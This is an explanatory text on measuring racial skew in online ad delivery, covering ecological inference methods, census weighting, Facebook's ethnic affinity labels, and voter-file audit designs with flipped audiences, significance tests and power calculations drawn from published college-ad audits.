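*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) plots the 1968 vote for George Wallace, a segregationist candidate for president. In North Carolina, Wallace did better in counties with larger Black populations because white voters there were more likely to choose him. In a survey, 0.3 percent of Black voters in the former Confederate states said they had voted for him, but the county totals alone would suggest that Black voters supported him. Similarly, if the white residents of Northside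 are younger than those of Lakeview and spend more time online, they may see the warehouse ad more often, and an auditor using zip-code totals could attribute the extra views to Black residents.

### Goodman's regression

In 1953 the statistician Leo Goodman described a way of estimating a separate rate for each group. It starts from an identity that holds exactly in any area with two groups, where *p* is the Black share of residents:

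**Share of residents reached = white rate × (1 − p) + Black rate × p**

Each area supplies one such equation with two unknown rates, so one area is not enough to find them. Goodman's regression assumes that each rate is the same in every area, apart from variation unrelated to *p*. The auditor can then plot the share of residents reached against *p* and fit a straight line. The line gives the white rate at *p* = 0 and the Black rate at *p* = 1.

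In the example, the regression line rises from 0.84 percent in Lakeview, where *p* is 0.1, to 1.12 percent in Northside, where *p* is 0.8. That is 0.28 points over a distance of 0.7, or 0.4 points over the full range from 0 to 1. Extending the line to 0 and 1 gives estimates of 0.8 percent for white residents and 1.2 percent for Black residents. These estimates are exactly right if delivery depends only on race. But the regression gives the same estimates in the other two cases, because the counts are the same. If delivery depends only on place, the true rates are about 1.09 percent for Black residents and 0.89 percent for white residents. In the mixed case, they are 0.96 percent for Black residents and 1.0 percent for white residents.

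Extending a regression line beyond the data can also give impossible results. If the ad had reached only 10 people in Lakeview, the regression would have estimated the white rate at −0.05 percent.

Both problems came up in a lawsuit over whether Los Angeles County's electoral districts split up the Hispanic vote. The plaintiffs used Goodman's regression to show that Hispanic and non-Hispanic voters backed different candidates. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990) criticised the method in *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights*. They were working for the county's law firm, but some of their evidence is hard to dispute. In one contest the regression estimated that 231 percent of Hispanic voters had supported a candidate. The assumption of constant rates also looked doubtful, because Hispanic residents of heavily Hispanic areas differed from those elsewhere. The share of Hispanic voting-age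 citizens who had finished high school fell from about 70 percent in areas with almost no Hispanic residents to about 24 percent in areas where almost all residents were Hispanic.

They proposed what they called the *neighborhood model*, which assumes that Hispanic and non-Hispanic voters in the same precinct behave alike. Census weighting makes the same assumption about people who see an ad. Freedman and colleagues compared the two methods on party registration, for which they had the actual figures:

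| Registered as Democrats | Hispanic | Non-Hispanic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 66.8% | 53.5% | 13.3 points |
| Goodman's regression | 80.5% | 50.1% | 30.4 points |
| Neighborhood model | 61.0% | 54.5% | 6.5 points |

The regression's estimate of the gap was more than twice the actual size, and the neighborhood model's estimate was half the actual size. The researchers considered this result favorable to their neighborhood model because its individual estimates were closer. But for an auditor trying to detect a gap, underestimating it by half is also a serious error.

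### King's method

The political scientist Gary King published a more elaborate method in 1997, which starts from the range of rates possible in each area. In Northside, for instance, a Black rate of 1.4 percent would require a white rate of zero, and a Black rate of zero would require a white rate of 5.6 percent. The other possible pairs lie on a straight line between these two. King's method assumes that the true pairs for all areas come from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100 percent. It estimates that distribution from the data, then uses it to find the most plausible part of each area's line. Its estimates therefore always fall within the possible range, and it gives a figure for each area as well as an overall figure.

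The method needs many areas to estimate the distribution, so two zip codes are not enough. More areas would not remove the main difficulty, which is that the method assumes the same distribution applies whatever an area's racial make-up. Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that this is Goodman's assumption again.

One test used more than five million registered voters in North Carolina, a state that records both race and party. The records showed that 73.8 percent of Black voters and 19.5 percent of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated the gap at 72 points. Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the estimate for Black voters as a whole.

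One remedy is to compare areas that are alike in other ways. Kuriwaki and McCartan used a model that let rates vary with each precinct's income, education, age, population density and distance from a city. This reduced the error in the gap by 6 points, but it was still too large. An auditor with Google's figures for hundreds of zip codes could try the same thing, but it would help little if income and distance from the city almost determine where Black people live. Zip codes that match on both would then have nearly the same Black share, leaving little to compare.

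Census weighting and Goodman's regression err in opposite directions, so an auditor can sometimes use them together to bound the true racial gap. This works if Black residents are reached at least as often as white residents within areas of similar racial make-up, and if people of either race are reached at least as often in areas where more Black people live. Census weighting then gives a gap no larger than the true one, and regression gives a gap no smaller, so the truth lies between them, as it did in Los Angeles. An auditor could report the two figures as a range, but would have to defend both assumptions. In the mixed case in the table of possible audiences, the assumption about similar areas fails and the true figure falls outside the range.

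### Bounds that need no assumption

Also in 1953, Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis worked out what area totals prove without any assumption about behaviour. If an ad reached *R* people in an area with *B* Black and *W* white residents, then:

- **Fewest possible Black viewers:** *R* − *W*, or zero if that is negative
- **Most possible Black viewers:** *R* or *B*, whichever is smaller

Northside has 2,000 white and 8,000 Black residents, so its 112 viewers could have been all white or all Black. The same is true of Lakeview's 84 viewers. The Duncan–Davis bounds on the Black share of the audience therefore run from 0 to 100 percent.

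These bounds would be tighter if the ad had reached more people. Suppose it reached 50 times as many in each place, or 5,600 in Northside and 4,200 in Lakeview. At most 2,000 of the Northside viewers could be white, so at least 3,600 were Black. In Lakeview, at most 1,000 were Black. The Black share of the whole audience is therefore between 3,600 and 6,600 out of 9,800, or between 37 and 67 percent. Even when the ad reaches about half of all residents, this range still includes the 45 percent that would mean no skew.

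Bounds also tighten as areas become more segregated, but with so few viewers the segregation has to be almost total. If Northside were 98 percent Black, its 200 white residents could still account for all 112 viewers. If it were 99.5 percent Black, only 50 residents would be white, so at least 62 viewers would have to be Black. In general, the lower bound rises above zero only when the share of residents reached is larger than the white share of residents. Elections often meet this condition because a large part of the population votes, but small test ads almost never do.

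A mild assumption can narrow the bounds. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* (Jiang and colleagues, 2020) lets each group's rate change with the make-up of the area, but only in a straight line, and tests this approach on 8,430 datasets with known true answers. The plain bounds can also serve as a check on regression estimates. An estimate that falls outside them probably rests on wrong assumptions, but bounds of 0 to 100 percent can rule out only impossible figures.

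### How much of a racial skew census weighting misses

If delivery depends only on race, the error can be calculated exactly. Let *b* and *w* be the rates at which the ad reaches Black and white residents, and let *d* = *b* − *w*. Let *p̄* be the Black share of all residents and *r̄* the share of all residents the ad reaches. To keep the algebra short, suppose every area has the same population.

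1. An area with a Black share of *p* has a reach rate of *w* + *dp*.
2. The true Black share of the audience is *b* × *p̄* / *r̄*. Subtracting *p̄*, and using the fact that *b* − *r̄* = *d*(1 − *p̄*), gives a true skew of *d* × *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *r̄*.
3. Census weighting multiplies each area's reach rate by *p*, averages the results and divides by *r̄*. Subtracting *p̄* from that gives a measured skew of *d* × Var(*p*) / *r̄*, where Var(*p*) is the variance of the Black share across areas.
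4. Dividing the measured skew by the true skew cancels *d* and *r̄*:

**Fraction of the true skew recovered = Var(p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]**

The denominator is the largest possible variance, which would occur if every area were all Black or all white. The fraction therefore measures segregation. In the example, the Black shares of 0.8 and 0.1 are each 0.35 away from their average of 0.45, so the variance is 0.35², or 0.1225. Dividing this by 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475, gives 0.495. Census weighting accordingly estimates a skew of 5.0 points when the true skew is 10.1.

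Larger areas make this much worse because they mix more kinds of neighbourhood. If two media markets of equal size are 30 percent and 10 percent Black, the variance is 0.01 and *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) is 0.16, so census weighting would recover one-sixteenth of the true skew. A skew of 10 points would show up as 0.6 points. Meta reports location only by market, so an auditor who used census weighting on a Meta ad and found almost no skew would learn very little about the true skew.

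Running paired ads doesn't solve this. The fraction depends only on where people live, so it shrinks both ads' skews, and the difference between them, in the same proportion. An auditor could undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured skew by the fraction. In the example, that gives 10.1 points, which is correct if delivery depends only on race. But this correction is Goodman's regression in another form, so it gives a wrong answer whenever the regression does.

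In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) give a more general result that does not require the rates to be constant. Weighting by probabilities of race understates a gap whenever the group with the higher overall rate also has the higher rate among people who look the same in the data, which here means people in the same zip code. The understatement can be large even with better data than a zip code. In their test on North Carolina voters, they used probabilities based on surnames as well as location, and weighting still put the Black–white gap in Democratic registration at 24.1 points when it was really 54.6.

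### Facebook's racial profiles and the census

Goodman's regression would be safer if platforms reached each racial group at the same rate everywhere. A tool that Facebook has since withdrawn provides some evidence on whether they do. The company did not ask users their race, but it sorted some of them into "ethnic affinity" groups, such as African American, based on what they liked, posted and clicked on, and it let advertisers aim ads at a group.

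For *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024) bought ads aimed at each of these groups for a week in August 2017. The ads led to a government page about federal jobs and reached more than 531,000 people in their twenties across 192 media markets. Here Facebook supplied the racial label, and the researchers used the census to check it.

Across markets, the labels matched the census well. For each extra thousand Black residents of a given age group and sex, the ads aimed at Black users reached about 1.8 more people a day, after controlling for total population. An extra thousand residents of any race added only about 0.05. So Facebook had inferred something closely related to race without asking users their race. But as Robinson's regions show, labels can match the census closely across large areas even when many individual labels are wrong.

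The match also varied by region. Relative to the number of Black residents, ads aimed at Black users reached more people in states where slavery was legal in 1861 than in other states. Ads aimed at the other groups did not show this pattern. Matthew and colleagues found a larger difference in the number of users Facebook had placed in its African American audience. That number equaled 134 percent of the Black population of the same age in the former slave states and 88 percent elsewhere. The 88 percent is somewhat too low because they counted missing audiences as zero, and these were more common outside the South.

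A larger Black population can't explain the difference, since the figures are relative to that population. Clicks from these users were also no cheaper in the former slave states. Matthew and colleagues think that Facebook was better at recognising Black users there. Its software relied on pages that were far more popular with Black users than with others, such as the page of the hair-care brand WaveBuilder, which had an affinity score of 212 among young Black men. The former slave states had more such pages, with larger Black audiences relative to the population. Matthew and colleagues argue that where Black people are a larger part of the local population, they are more likely to share interests that set them apart online. They call this evidence suggestive and say they could not test the mechanism directly.

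Better recognition alone can't explain an audience equal to 134 percent of the Black population. Some of the excess may be duplicate accounts or people who gave a false age, but the group also included white users. Zang's *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* (2021) tested it against North Carolina's voter list in January 2020, shortly before Facebook withdrew the group. A year later, the similar-sounding option "African-American Culture" contained 75 percent fewer white users than the old group had. In a state like North Carolina, Facebook may therefore have been labelling more Black users correctly while also mislabelling more white users.

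Either way, the rate at which these ads reached people depended on the racial make-up of the market. Reach per Black resident was lowest in markets where Black people were less than 1 percent of the population and highest where they were more than 20 percent, though it did not rise steadily in between. Once Matthew and colleagues accounted for this, the difference between former slave states and other states disappeared. Goodman's regression assumes that rates do not vary with a place's make-up in this way. These ads were aimed at a racial label, and an ad aimed at everyone might behave differently. But the software that delivers ordinary ads also learns from what people like and click on, so an auditor has no good reason to assume that its rates are constant from place to place.

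### Errors in the counts themselves

In practice, the numbers of viewers and residents both contain errors, which the example so far leaves out. Some of these errors are larger than the skew the auditor is trying to measure.

Most importantly, residents are not the same as users. Suppose that 5,600 people in Northside and 4,200 in Lakeview have accounts on the platform. The ad would then have reached exactly 2 percent of users in both places, and the apparent preference for Northside would come entirely from who has an account. A paired ad helps rule this out. If a second ad with the same settings reached 98 people in each zip code, the number of accounts can't explain why the warehouse ad did better in Northside. Matthew and colleagues chose people in their twenties partly because nearly everyone of that age, whatever their race, was then on Facebook or Instagram, which made the census a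 fair stand-in for users.

A few location errors can reverse the direction of an estimated skew. Google may report a place that someone was searching about. On Facebook, according to Zang, an advertiser who chose a location could reach people who lived there, had recently been there or were travelling there. Suppose that 20 of the 112 Northside viewers were commuters who live in Lakeview. Census weighting gave each of them an 80 percent chance of being Black instead of 10 percent. Moving them to the right zip code lowers the estimated number of Black viewers from 98 to 84, and the Black share of the audience from 50.0 to 42.9 percent. Correcting the location of about one viewer in ten changes a 5-point skew toward Black people into a 2-point skew away from them.

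Some zip codes, such as one that serves a single large office building, have no matching ZIP Code Tabulation Area. If the auditor drops viewers in these zip codes, the audience will be missing people who use the platform at work. If the auditor assigns them to the surrounding area, their race will be estimated from residents who may differ from them racially.

McCartan and colleagues list three sources of error in the census itself: it misses some members of minority groups, the Census Bureau deliberately adds small random errors to protect privacy, and the figures go out of date as people are born, die and move. For areas the size of a zip code, these usually matter less than misplaced viewers. If the census had missed 3 percent of Northside's Black residents, for example, it would put the Black share at 79.5 percent instead of 80. The privacy errors matter more in very small areas, where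 a few people can noticeably change the percentages. An auditor who switches from zip codes to city blocks to get more segregated areas will have less accurate counts.

### What an auditor can claim

The safest claim from the Northside and Lakeview figures is that the ad reached 112 people per 10,000 residents in a mostly Black zip code and 84 in a mostly white one. This claim is about places, so it needs no assumption about any viewer's race, though it depends on the reported locations being right. If a paired ad reached 98 people in each, the auditor can also say that the platform delivered a larger part of the warehouse ad's audience to Northside, subject to a test of whether chance could explain the difference. The difference between places may matter in itself, because a neighbourhood that sees few job ads is at a disadvantage whatever the race of the residents who miss them.

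An auditor who makes a claim about racial groups has to state the assumption behind it. The auditor can say that if the ad reached each group at the same rate in both zip codes, it reached 1.2 percent of Black residents and 0.8 percent of white residents. Or the auditor can say that if the ad reached neighbours at the same rate regardless of race, its audience was 50 percent Black. Stating only the percentages would hide that the data fit an audience that was 44 percent Black equally well.

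More viewers would make the counts more precise, but would not let an auditor tell which assumption is right unless the ad reached a large part of the population. Using more sharply segregated areas would help well before that point. If everyone who could see the ad were Black in one area and white in the other, census weighting would recover the whole skew and the Duncan–Davis bounds would narrow to a single number. Few real places are that segregated, but an auditor with a voter file can choose which residents of each area are able to see the ad.

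## Building an audience whose location reveals race, and testing the difference

An auditor can avoid guessing race from area averages by controlling who can see the ad. Suppose the auditor uploads a list made up only of Black voters from the Raleigh area and white voters from the Charlotte area. A viewer the platform reports in Raleigh is then one of the Black voters, and a viewer in Charlotte is one of the white voters, unless someone has travelled or moved.

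### Reading race off a regional report

Ali and colleagues used this design for their Facebook ads in 2019. North Carolina's voter file gives each registered voter's name, address and race, and often a phone number, so they could sort voters by race and DMA, and Facebook could find many of the voters' accounts. One audience combined 400,000 white voters from Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham with 400,000 Black voters from four other DMAs. Another swapped the races between the two groups of DMAs, and a larger one held about 900,000 voters of each race.

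The fullest use of the design so far is an audit of college ads by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. They divided the DMAs that cover North Carolina into two groups and, for each audience, took Black voters from one group and white voters from the other. They also published part of one of Meta's reports, which is enough to show how an auditor reads it:

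| DMA | People reached | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Raleigh–Durham | 712 | 1 |
| Greenville–Spartanburg | 256 | 1 |
| Wilmington | 178 | 1 |
| Charlotte | 562 | 2 |
| Greensboro | 386 | 2 |
| Greenville–New Bern | 229 | 2 |

If the Black voters on the list came from group 1, these rows represent 1,146 Black viewers and 1,177 white viewers, so the audience was 49 percent Black. If they came from group 2, the audience was 51 percent Black. Meta's report is identical in both cases, and only the auditor knows which list was used.

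### Choosing the colleges

Imana and colleagues wanted pairs of ads that offered users much the same thing but were historically associated with different racial groups, so they paired ads for for-profit and public colleges. In 2022, Black students made up 25 percent of enrolment at US for-profit colleges and 14 percent at public ones, and critics have accused for-profit colleges of targeting racial minorities in their recruitment. If Meta's software had learned from past contact between users and colleges, it might show a new for-profit ad to more Black users even when the advertiser had targeted Black and white users equally.

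They kept only colleges with at least 5,000 students, online part-time degrees and current advertising on Meta. They also looked for colleges that admitted roughly half of their applicants or more, so that differences in the viewers' schooling would matter little. Three for-profit and nine public colleges remained. They ranked the for-profit colleges by how far enrolment leaned towards Black students and the public ones by how far it leaned towards white students, then matched them from the top:

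- Strayer University (79 percent Black) with Colorado State University (7 percent)
- Monroe College (42 percent) with Arizona State University (7 percent)
- American InterContinental University (29 percent) with Fort Hays State University (2 percent)

The match is not perfect, since Monroe admitted 49 percent of applicants and Arizona State 73 percent, and one college may be better known than another. Imana and colleagues reduced this problem by avoiding elite colleges and advertising in a state with no ties to any of the six.

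Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. A paired comparison would work with unequal numbers, but Imana and colleagues kept them equal so that the audit itself would not discriminate. Both ads in a pair ran for the same 24 hours, each with a $50 budget and the goal of sending people to the college's website. In the first round, the pictures showed a campus or a logo and no faces, and the headlines differed only in the college's name. Meta did not require education ads to carry the label it uses for housing, job and credit ads, and the researchers did not add it, so Meta's corrective for ads with that label did not apply.

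### Flipping the audience

Coding race by region makes the effects of race and place indistinguishable in the data. If people in Raleigh spend more time on Facebook than people in Charlotte, an ad aimed at Black voters in Raleigh and white voters in Charlotte will reach a larger share of the Black voters for that reason alone. The remedy is to run the ad again on a *flipped audience*, with Black voters from the places that supplied white voters before, and vice versa.

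Let *r* be the race effect, meaning the number of percentage points by which the Black share of the audience departs from 50 because of anything connected with race. Let *g* be the place effect, the number of points added when Black voters come from group 1 because people there are easier to reach. Then:

- **Original audience:** Black share = 50 + *r* + *g*
- **Flipped audience:** Black share = 50 + *r* − *g*
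- **Average of the two:** 50 + *r*

Half the difference between the two runs is *g*. If the race effect is stronger in one group of places than in the other, the average is midway between the two effects.

The place effect can be large. In additional experiments, Imana and colleagues used whole states instead of DMAs, pairing voters from Florida with voters from North Carolina. About 52 percent of the people who saw one American InterContinental ad were Black when the Black voters came from Florida, and 70 percent were Black when they came from North Carolina. Solving the two equations gives *r* = 11 and *g* = −9. An auditor who had run only one version would have reported either a slight Black majority or a large one, depending on which state supplied the Black voters. Imana and colleagues suspect that people use the platform differently in the two states, but only Meta has the data to confirm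 it.

(Adding effects in percentage points is an approximation that works well near 50 percent. The same calculation with the logarithms of the odds puts the average at 61.4 percent instead of 61.)

Pairing the ads removes most of the place effect, as it does with the effects of price and who is online. In the state experiment, flipping the audience changed the Black share of the for-profit ad's audience by 18 points, but the gap between that ad and the Fort Hays State ad changed only from 12 points to 17. The gap changed less because whatever made North Carolinians easier to reach affected both ads.

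The flip is still needed when location affects the two ads differently. In Ali and colleagues' housing example, people in Wilmington might want cheap houses and people in Charlotte might want luxury rentals, whatever their race. That regional taste would look like racial steering if the ads ran on only one arrangement of voters, so they ran their housing ads on both the original and the flipped audience. But they ran their job and music ads only on the large audience, in which all the white voters came from Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham. Regional differences in demand for, say, lumber work could explain part of the racial skew among those ads, though probably not gaps as wide as the ones they found.

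### Testing whether chance could explain the gap

Two ads with no skew between them will rarely reach exactly the same share of Black users, just as two runs of 1,500 coin tosses will rarely produce the same number of heads. The *z-test for two proportions* compares the gap between the ads with the size of gap that chance usually produces. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the Black shares of the two audiences, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of people in them, and *s* the Black share when the two audiences are added together:

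**Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

The denominator is the *standard error*, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. In one of the college experiments, an ad for DeVry University reached an audience that was 52 percent Black, and the Colorado State ad beside it reached one that was 44 percent Black. With a round figure of 1,500 people per ad, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The gap is 0.52 − 0.44 = 0.08.
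2. The combined Black share is 0.48, and 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496.
3. Multiplying by (1/1,500 + 1/1,500) gives 0.000333, whose square root is 0.0182.
4. Z = 0.08 / 0.0182, or about 4.4.

If the platform treated the ads alike, chance would produce a Z of 4.4 or more about six times in a million. The actual ads reached nearly 1,700 people each, and Imana and colleagues calculated a Z of 4.80.

Their threshold for significance was a Z of 1.64, which chance would exceed 5 percent of the time. The test is *one-sided* because it counts only gaps in the predicted direction, with the for-profit ad reaching relatively more Black users. This is defensible here because enrolment figures supplied the prediction before the ads ran. Choosing the direction after seeing the results would double the false-positive rate to 10 percent. Ali and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 2.576.

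The test has to use counts of people reached, not impressions. If each ad had reached 1,500 people who each saw it twice, entering 3,000 impressions per ad would raise the Z in the example from 4.4 to 6.2, although no more people had seen either ad.

### What the college ads showed

The table gives each run's gap in percentage points. A positive gap means that the for-profit college's ad reached an audience with a larger Black share. The "realistic" ads came from a second round, described below.

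| Pair | Neutral, original | Neutral, flipped | Realistic, original | Realistic, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 3 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 |

All six neutral-image gaps were in the predicted direction, and five were statistically significant. The exception was the 2-point gap for American InterContinental on the flipped audience, with a Z of 1.32. Imana and colleagues suggest that this pair showed less skew because its two colleges differ less in the racial makeup of their students than the other pairs do.

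Since the ads were paired, the gaps must come from how Meta's software handled two similar ads for different colleges. The experiment doesn't show what the software was responding to. Each ad linked to its college's website, and the software could have used the college's name, the linked page or the history of people who had visited that page.

For the second round, Imana and colleagues took real ads from Meta's public library. They labelled the people in each college's ads by apparent race and found more Black faces in the for-profit colleges' ads and more white faces in the public colleges' ads. They then picked one representative ad for each college and ran the pairs again. All six gaps were significant. For Strayer on the flipped audience, the gap rose from 7 points to 11.

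That rise alone is weak evidence. Each gap has a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the standard error of the rise is about 2.4 points, and chance could plausibly produce a change of 4. The stronger evidence is that every gap grew, and those for American InterContinental grew by 9 and 11 points. The colleges' own choice of pictures set off this growth, and the software turned that choice into a difference in who saw the ads. The pictures also came with each college's usual wording, so the experiment can't show that the faces alone caused the growth, though Kaplan and colleagues had already shown with controlled portraits that a face can have such an effect.

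The private colleges in the last round were DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, which had all faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Imana and colleagues chose the three largest from a list that the advocacy group Veterans Education Success compiled in 2018. They paired them with the same public colleges and used realistic ads to see whether delivery would be skewed even if the private colleges had since changed their practices. In all three pairs, the private college's ad reached an audience with a larger Black share. DeVry's gap was 8 points on both the original and the flipped audience. Another pair had a gap of 5 points on both, and the third had gaps of 1 and 2 points, which were not significant.

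### How many viewers a test needs

A gap that falls short of significance may mean that there is no skew, or that too few people saw the ads to reveal it. The probability that a test will detect a skew of a given size is its *power*. Auditors can choose the power they want before buying the ads, and 80 percent is a common choice. When about half of the viewers are Black, the number of people each ad must reach is roughly:

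**n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / D² = 3.09 / D²**

Here *D* is the true skew, written as a fraction. The significance threshold is 1.645 standard errors. If the true skew is 0.842 standard errors beyond that threshold, the measured skew will fall below the threshold by chance one time in five.

| True skew | People needed per ad |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 300 |
| 5 points | about 1,200 |
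| 2 points | about 7,700 |
| 1 point | about 31,000 |

Halving the skew quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The college ads with neutral pictures reached around 1,900 people each for $50, which was enough to detect a skew of 5 points but too few to reliably detect one of 2. Detecting a 2-point skew would take 7,700 people per ad, at a cost of about $200 at the same rate. To detect a 1-point skew, each ad would have to reach more people than the 30,000 on the uploaded list.

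If the true skew for American InterContinental was 2.5 points, the average of its two runs, each run had only about a 47 percent chance of detecting it, so one significant result and one miss is unsurprising. The two runs can also be combined, because flipping the audience means that no voter is in both. Adding their Z values, 2.07 and 1.32, and dividing by the square root of 2 gives 2.40, which is well above the threshold. The neutral-image results are therefore better evidence of a small skew for this pair than a count of significant tests suggests.

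In their later work on inferred race, Imana and colleagues write that auditors often have to work with small samples and with skews that are small but real.

### Correcting for several tests

At the 5 percent level, an auditor who runs six independent tests on a platform with no skew has a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest protection is the *Bonferroni correction*, which Ali and colleagues used. It divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each of the six tests uses a threshold of 0.83 percent. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5 percent but makes small skews harder to detect.

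*Holm's correction*, which Imana and colleagues used, gives the same protection and misses less. The auditor ranks the results from strongest to weakest, and divides 5 percent by six for the strongest, by five for the next and so on. The first result that fails its threshold ends the procedure, and everything below it fails too. Applied to the six neutral-image tests, it works out like this:

| Test | Z | Probability by chance | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
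|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer, flipped | 4.58 | 0.0002% | 0.83% | Yes |
| Strayer, original | 4.06 | 0.002% | 1.00% | Yes |
| Monroe, flipped | 3.05 | 0.1% | 1.25% | Yes |
| Monroe, original | 2.67 | 0.4% | 1.67% | Yes |
| American InterContinental, original | 2.07 | 1.9% | 2.50% | Yes |
| American InterContinental, flipped | 1.32 | 9.3% | 5.00% | No |

Five of the six results remain significant after the correction, as they were before it. The fifth, however, would have failed under Bonferroni, or under Holm with a two-sided test, which would have doubled its probability to 3.8 percent. The four results for Strayer and Monroe pass under any of these rules.

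A correction for multiple testing covers only the tests the auditor counts, so an auditor who tried twenty pairs of colleges and reported the best three would need to correct for all twenty.

### People who see both ads

The z-test assumes the two audiences are independent samples. Two ads aimed at the same list can break this assumption, because some people will see both and count in both totals. If each ad had reached 1,900 people chosen at random from 30,000, about 120 people would have seen both, or 6 percent of each audience. The overlap would be larger if many voters on the list had no account. Imana and colleagues limited the overlap by making the audience large compared with the number of people the ads would reach.

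Moderate overlap of this kind is unlikely to create a false skew. A person who sees both ads is counted under the same race for both, which brings the two shares closer together and makes the test slightly too conservative.

A more serious concern is that delivery software doesn't pick viewers independently. If a few early clicks come from one kind of user, the software may show the ad to more users like them. Two identical ads could then reach audiences that differ by more than the formula allows, and the formula would understate how likely such a gap was to arise by chance. An auditor can't rule this out from a single pair of ads, however many people the ads reach, because all of those people came from the same run of the software.

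### Repeating the test on fresh audiences

The best check is to repeat the whole experiment with people who have not seen the ads. Repeating it with the same audience is a weaker test because viewers may respond differently the second time, and the software has already learned from their first response. Imana and colleagues therefore drew random subsets of the voter file for their experiments, and used separate subsets for the trial ads they ran to choose the audience size.

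Small audiences make it possible to build many separate lists. One of their groups of DMAs had about 697,000 Black voters, enough for 46 lists of 15,000. Ali and colleagues had put 400,000 Black voters in each of their smaller audiences, which left too few voters to build many more.

The original and flipped runs also serve as replications of each other. Sampling error alone would typically make the gaps from two runs differ by about 2 points. In the table of college results, the gaps differ by 1 point in five of the six comparisons and by 3 points in the other, so the software's unpredictability and place effects specific to one ad can't have added much. The state-level gaps varied somewhat more, by up to 5 points.

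When Imana and colleagues later tested Meta's corrective for housing ads, they repeated each experiment on three separate audiences but flipped none of them. Flipping would have doubled the cost, and they noted that it had made little difference before. Skipping it was reasonable for DMAs within North Carolina, but would have been a poor choice for Florida and North Carolina, where location moved the Black share of one ad's audience by 9 points in each direction.

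### Significance and size

A large Z means that chance is a poor explanation for a gap, but the gap may still be small. An 8-point skew measured on 1,500 people per ad gives a Z of 4.4, and a 1-point skew measured on 100,000 people per ad gives nearly the same Z. An auditor with enough money to reach large audiences could find a statistically significant skew between almost any two ads.

Readers therefore need both the gap and its margin of error. In the DeVry example, with 1,500 people per ad, the estimated share of viewers who were Black was 8 percentage points higher for DeVry than for Colorado State, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.4 to 11.6 points. The odds that a viewer was Black were 1.38 times as high for DeVry. This ratio is useful for comparing audits because the make-up of the list cancels out. Whether 8 points is a lot depends on what the ad offers and how many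 people an ordinary campaign reaches.

### Accounts that don't match and people who move

In their test of the housing corrective, Imana and colleagues measured how far unequal matching can unbalance an audience. They uploaded each racial group separately and recorded how many accounts Meta reported finding. Meta gives this figure only as a range, so they used the midpoint. Lists that were half Black and half white became audiences about 43 percent Black and 57 percent white, so Meta matched white voters about 1.3 times as often as Black voters. Women were also over-represented, at 55 percent.

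If an uploaded list is 50 percent Black but the accounts matched to it are 43 percent Black, an ad that reaches those accounts in exact proportion will appear to skew 7 percentage points away from Black users when its audience is compared with the list. A paired test avoids this error.

About 10 percent of Ali and colleagues' ads went to people outside the DMAs they had chosen, because voters were travelling, had moved or had out-of-date entries in the file. They could not tell these viewers' race, so they left them out. The proportion was similar whatever they advertised, so excluding these viewers probably did little to distort comparisons between ads.

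Viewers who cross from one group of DMAs to the other cause more error, because the auditor counts them as the wrong race and cannot tell. If 3 percent of the Black viewers and 3 percent of the white viewers have crossed over, an audience that is 52 percent Black will appear to be 51.9 percent Black, and one that is 44 percent Black will appear to be 44.4 percent, so the gap between the two ads shrinks from 8 points to about 7.5. These errors make a skew look smaller, and they don't create one if people cross at the same rate whichever ad they see.

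### Changes to the platform's rules

The design depends on advertisers being able to upload a list of named people and see results by region. Meta offers both features for other reasons and can change either, as it did in June 2026 when it replaced DMAs with Comscore markets. An auditor repeating the college study would have to sort voters into the new markets before uploading them. As a precaution, the auditor could leave out voters from counties near a boundary, since the voter file contains far more people than an audience needs.

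Other reports have become less dependable too. According to Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), since August 6 some advertising accounts may get no results by device, by hour in the viewer's local time or by how often people saw an ad until an administrator turns these reports on. Auditors could use these breakdowns to check whether two ads ran under the same conditions. Imana and colleagues used a script to collect the running totals at least once an hour, and the same method would give other auditors a record of when each ad was delivered without Meta's hourly report.

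Auditors could use states instead if regional reporting changes again, but they would need voter files that record race from at least two states. The Florida results show that they would also need to flip the audience.

### Where the voter file records race

Few states make this possible. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *Voter Roll Privacy* (2024), states vary widely in what they collect, and the federal registration form requires race only in some of them. WhoWhatWhy's *Asking Voters About Race* lists eight states whose own forms ask for race: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Tennessee. Even these states' records can have gaps. The Election Assistance Commission's *NVRA instructions Alabama English* (2025) instruct applicants to fill in the box for race, but Alabama does not reject those who leave it blank.

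Most of the eight states are in the South, so auditors know much less about delivery in states such as California or New York. The method also works best for groups with many people in the file. Of the 7.6 million people in Ali and colleagues' North Carolina data, 93 percent had reported their race as Black or white, and fewer than 1 percent of those described themselves as Hispanic. The 2024 college audit also compared only Black and white voters.

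In these states, a voter list leaves out non-citizens, most people under 18 and adults who have not registered, and the platform then drops the voters it can't match to an account. Corpus and Koenecke regard voter records as reliable but note that audits built on them exclude people whose demographic details are missing. The measured gap between two ads is still sound for the people on the list. Extending it to everyone on the platform means assuming that the software treats unregistered users in much the same way, and an auditor who depends on voter files can't test that assumption.

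## Adding surnames where voter files record no race

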